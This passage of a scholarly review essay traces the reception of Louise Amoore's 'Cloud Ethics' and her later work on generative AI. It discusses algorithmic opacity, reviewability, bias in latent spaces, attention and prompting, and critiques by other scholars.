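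Cobbe and colleagues do not cite Amoore, so they were not trying to refute her. Like her, they doubt that explaining the model is enough, and they think an algorithmic system consists of people as well as code. They add to her partial accounts somebody with a duty to keep the account and somebody else with the power to demand it. This comes closer to answering Gilbert than Amoore's own reply does, although imposing such duties on many private companies would take new laws or contracts.

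They also separate kinds of opacity that Amoore tends to treat together. "Intrinsic" opacity comes from the mismatch between a model's mathematics and human reasoning, and her claim that opacity is permanent fits this kind best. "Intentional" opacity arises when a company conceals its methods for commercial reasons, and "unwitting" opacity when the people in charge never thought to keep the relevant records. Laws and better habits can reduce these last two kinds, even if intrinsic opacity remains.

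The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that even technical opacity is often overstated. An organisation chooses how inscrutable a model to use, and it can disclose the system's objectives and training data however complicated the model is. They regard decision-makers as agents of the public who may use secrecy for their own ends. If a system's errors fall much more heavily on one social group than another, they would put the burden on the organisation to argue against disclosing more. Their discussion of inscrutable algorithms does not mention Amoore either, but it supports Maschewski and Nosthoff's suspicion that opacity can be convenient.

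Cobbe and colleagues list several limits of reviewability. Too many records can overwhelm a reviewer or expose the people they describe. Records will not show a company's business model or who gains power from automation, so they would not resolve Thornton's complaint. Judges mostly do not review the merits of a decision, so an agency could document every step of a crime-prediction system and satisfy a court without facing Dwyer's question about whether it should be predicting crime at all. The A-level students faced a similar question and demanded that the government scrap the formula, and the Brooklyn tenants kept the cameras' software out of their building.

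## Later use and reassessment, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after Duke published *Cloud Ethics*. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who works on military technology, thought Amoore's argument also applied to programs that write essays and draw pictures, although most of the systems in the book sort or score people. In a forum on the book in the journal *Political Geography*, she credited Amoore with "presciently" raising questions that had since become more pertinent.

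Duke's website quotes a few sentences from Schwarz and from the other contributors, M. Beatrice Fazi, Sam Kinsley and Gillian Rose. The publisher selected them as praise, and none contains a criticism. Fazi singles out partial accounts, which she calls "both conditioned and conditioning", meaning that circumstances shape an explanation, which then shapes what people do. Kinsley mostly admires Amoore's conduct as a researcher. Rose thinks the book vital "if machine learning is indeed as much fabulation as technique", where fabulation means the invention of stories. A chatbot that makes up a court case meets Rose's condition in a fairly plain sense, but it takes more argument to show that a program scoring visa applicants is also fabulating.

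The book's discussion of the chatbot Tay supports Schwarz well, because Tay generated text and Amoore saw its racist posts as part of how it ordinarily worked. OpenAI later conceded something similar about GPT-4, a much larger model. *A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which the company acknowledges that the potential to generate harmful content would "remain latent" despite the safety measures.

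### What changed when the labels went

*A world model* is also the best guide to what does not carry over from *Cloud Ethics*. It keeps the book's ideas of foreclosure and the unattributable, but argues that critics of AI have concentrated on classification and need to ask different questions about generative models. Amoore wrote the paper with three co-authors, one of whom, Benjamin Jacobsen, had reviewed the book.

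A classifier learns how inputs relate to labels, such as how photographs relate to the word "tank". Computer scientists call this discriminative modelling. A generative model estimates how the data as a whole are distributed and draws new examples from that estimate. Suppose the invented border agency has records of 100 past travellers:

| | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Booked early | 6 | 54 |
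| Booked late | 20 | 20 |

A classifier needs to learn only that officers stopped 10 percent of the early bookers and 50 percent of the late ones. A generative model learns the share of travellers in each of the four combinations of early or late booking and stopped or not stopped. It can therefore also generate fictional travellers, about one in five of them a late booker marked as stopped. If the agency recorded twenty yes-or-no features instead of two, there would be more than a million possible kinds of traveller, and the model could generate many that no officer had ever met. Amoore and colleagues mean roughly this when they argue that generative models yield more than the data they learned from.

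But the table also shows that the old problem remains. Anyone who knows the four shares can recover the classifier's 50 percent by dividing 20 by 40. If officers stopped late bookers out of prejudice, the generative model has learned that prejudice too, and it still makes sense to ask whose decisions it learned from.

Labels are also still in use. A language model trains by predicting the next word of a text, and the word that follows serves as the right answer, so companies can use enormous collections of text without anyone labelling it by hand. But to turn such a model into ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The book's questions apply to these people's judgements as much as to a border officer's.

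The idea of "ground truth" changes more. The term, the subject of one of the book's chapters, means the recorded answers that a classifier learns to reproduce. In next-word prediction, the only answer is the text itself, whether or not it is true. Amoore and her co-authors connect this with hallucination, in which a model states something false that is a probable continuation of the text. Amoore had argued in 2016 that critics could no longer rely on pointing out errors, but hallucination makes that kind of criticism more useful. When a chatbot cites a case that does not exist, for example, a lawyer can look it up and point out the error.

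### Three ways to hit a target

The article's main military example is a demonstration video for a Palantir platform. In the video, an image classifier flags unusual activity in Eastern Europe. The operator asks for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment", and a language model offers an air asset, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues argue that condensing many probabilities into three options "radically forecloses" the alternatives. They ask what distribution a model would have to learn to suggest de-escalation or a second look at the evidence.

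It is a good question, but the operator had asked for ways to attack, so a model that proposed talks would not have answered the request, however peaceful its training data. Much of the foreclosure in this example happened in that one typed sentence, and an inquiry could find out who typed it and whether the software or the unit's orders encouraged the wording. This helps answer the 2021 objection that Amoore's account leaves nobody to blame. The video is a sales demonstration, so it shows what Palantir was offering but isn't evidence of how any army has used it.

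Foreclosure can be less final with a language model than in the border program, which gives traveller A the same score however often an officer runs it. Language models usually choose among possible continuations partly at random, so asking again may produce a different answer. Suppose a model would suggest de-escalation 5 percent of the time. An officer who asks three separate times has about an 86 percent chance of never seeing that suggestion. A reviewer who asks sixty times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

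Amoore wants people to recover the alternatives that an algorithm rejected. With a generative model, they can sometimes do this by running the model again, but that helps little if a commander has already acted on its first three outputs.

### Bias with no data point to remove

The article's most serious revision concerns bias. Many image generators compress their training data into a smaller set of numerical features called a latent space, where similar images tend to lie close together. An engineer can pick a point between two faces and generate a face that belongs to no real person. Amoore and colleagues conclude that a racist or sexist output may not be traceable to any particular item in the training data. Correcting a discriminatory data set would then not be enough, because the model could still produce discriminatory outputs from points between its examples.

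Amoore and her co-authors extend this to nationality. Lawyers have removed nationality from the inputs of some government algorithms, as Foxglove did with the Home Office's visa system, but a language model may not need it as an input. The article cites an experiment in which Stanford researchers prompted GPT-3 with the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the words "Marie Curie was", and the model answered that she was Polish. They take this to show that it had learned the concept of nationality from the examples.

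The examples did something narrower. They indicated which fact about Curie to supply, but the fact itself had to come from the text the model trained on. For instance, a model might start with a 20 percent expectation that the text is a list of nationalities and an 80 percent expectation that it is something else. If it is a list, each name has a 90 percent chance of being followed by a nationality. Otherwise, the chance is 10 percent. After two nationalities, the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 for a list and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 for something else, so a list is now about 95 percent likely.

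This does not reduce the worry about nationality. A model that has learned so much about countries and their people can probably infer an applicant's nationality from a school, a surname or a turn of phrase, and a lawyer cannot fix that by having a column of data deleted. In 2023 the Home Office invited developers to a three-day "hackathon" to find ways of reducing the asylum backlog. One idea was to search thousands of hours of past asylum interviews for trends, and Amoore and her colleagues fear that a person's account of torture would be used to find tendencies in a population. A hackathon is a long way from a working system, though, and the article does not show that the government decided any claims this way.

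Bias may be detectable even when nobody can trace its source. An auditor could give a model the same visa application many times, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. The test would not show where a difference came from or detect every kind of discrimination. But a difference would be evidence that the applicant's lawyers could use, and getting it would not require finding the face or sentence in the training data that caused the bias.

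### Who sets the weights now

Amoore asks people to treat an algorithm's weights as a political matter, and generative models complicate this too. In the border program, the weight on late booking is the same for every traveller until the agency retrains the model. ChatGPT and similar models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer also has fixed weights, but it uses them to calculate new "attention" weights for each text, which set how much each word counts when the model processes another.

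In the sentence "The officer released the traveller because she was innocent", a model that reads the whole sentence at once may connect "she" mainly with the traveller. Changing "innocent" to "lenient" may shift the connection towards the officer without any retraining, so whoever writes the text helps to set some of the weights. Amoore and colleagues are more interested in what attention makes possible. Earlier language models worked through a sentence more or less in order, whereas a transformer can connect items far apart. They quote a genomics scientist who calls the new approach "radical empiricism" because biology, unlike chess and Go, has no rules written by people. They worry that governments will adopt the same attitude and act on whatever connections a model finds in people's records.

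Prompting also changes what critics can audit. An agency might once have tuned a general language model on immigration records, which critics could then ask to examine for bias. With "zero-shot" prompting, officials describe the task in ordinary words and provide no examples. Amoore and her colleagues note that this removes the specialised data set, and its absence makes the system harder to audit. An agency can still keep a record of every prompt and answer, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommended for automated decisions in general. A judge may even find the prompt easier to read than a set of weights.

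The article's example of prompting in government is the British Cabinet Office's trial of a tool to draft answers to parliamentary questions. The article argues that when ministers use such a model to decide whether to close a hospital, it will already have shaped the space in which they decide. Civil servants' briefing papers have always done this to some extent. The difference may be that a department can question the official who wrote a briefing, and that one model can shape many departments' briefings in the same way.

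### A pause, and what escapes the model

The article also rejects calls for a pause or moratorium on generative AI, which spread in 2023. Amoore and colleagues call such measures "manifestly insufficient". They think a pause treats the model as an external object that somebody can switch off, while the ways of thinking the model encourages continue in government. They also complain that the leading developers talk about future harms to avoid political responsibility for the present. Here Amoore comes closer to blaming identifiable companies than she usually did in the book or in her replies to its critics.

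An insufficient measure can still be worth having. For example, the A-level protesters whom Amoore supported got rid of Ofqual's formula without first having to change how everyone in government thought.

The article ends by returning to the unattributable, but changes the book's idea without fully acknowledging the change. The book located the unattributable in people and their relations, while the article finds signs of it in the failings of transformers, such as their trouble with unfamiliar data and with tasks that combine several steps. These failings are a weak basis for resistance, because engineers keep reducing them and models have become much more capable since 2024. The book's version does not have this problem, because although a better model might judge more accurately whether a marriage is a sham, the marriage would still not be equivalent to the data about it.

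### Amoore's own programme and other people's

Juan M. del Nido, who reviewed the book for the journal *Anthropos*, predicted that it would "travel well across most social sciences". Amoore herself took its ideas further in *Machine learning political orders* (2022), which extended foreclosure from single decisions to politics as a whole. She argued that a state which turns its problems into machine-learning problems shuts out claims that do not fit the model. She also co-wrote a 2022 article on how organisations reuse data in machine learning. Since October 2025 she has directed the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham, which has £10 million to spend over ten years. The grant shows that a major funder trusts her to lead research on the subject, but it is not evidence that the funder or anyone else agrees with *Cloud Ethics*.

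Scholars outside geography have also discussed the book. International relations scholars, including Marieke de Goede and Martin Coward, did so with Amoore at the British International Studies Association's *Author meets critics* session, and Fleur Johns, a professor of international law, hosted the UNSW conversation with her. These events show that some people in these fields were interested in the book, but they are not evidence that anyone there went on to use its concepts, still less that engineers or civil servants did.

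Citations can mislead in the same way. Thylstrup (2024), in *The Entanglements, Experiments, and Uncertainties of Algorithmic Regimes*, cites the book once, for the point that machine-learning projects are always entangled with their surroundings. She was one of Amoore's co-authors on the data reuse article, so her citation is hardly independent evidence of the book's influence.

Thylstrup's commentary is more useful for its argument, made without mentioning the book, that technology companies often benefit from the algorithmic errors that critics usually try to expose. Companies treat a failure as an experiment that shows what to build next, and in the worst cases they use it to "deflect state and corporate accountability". This complicates Amoore's hope that putting doubt back into an algorithm's outputs will open them to challenge. A border agency could describe its scores as provisional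 and still use them to stop people.

By 2026 other scholars were rejecting the "black box" on different grounds. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, do not cite Amoore and build mainly on the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Hans-Georg Gadamer. They argue that people who want to open the box make a category mistake, like a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Such people confuse how a system works with what is politically at stake in it. Uber drivers, for instance, have learned to exploit surge pricing without seeing the company's algorithm.

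Longo and Kudina's main case is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. One blogger found that the result "sounded like me without being about me". Others posted their portraits on Reddit, where one person said the flattering description fitted basically everyone on the site. Longo and Kudina think the politics happens when people correct what the model wrote and compare it in public. Amoore would share their doubts about disclosure, but she and her colleagues look for politics in the technical architecture, in latent spaces and attention. For Longo and Kudina, that comes close to looking inside the black box again.

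Longo and Kudina's approach works best for people who can read what an AI system has written about them and argue with it. A refused visa applicant may never see their score, and has no Reddit thread where they could learn that everyone from the same country got a similar one. Access to the system's records still matters a great deal for that applicant. Longo and Kudina leave room for this, since they want policymakers to study how people live with AI as well as audit models and data.
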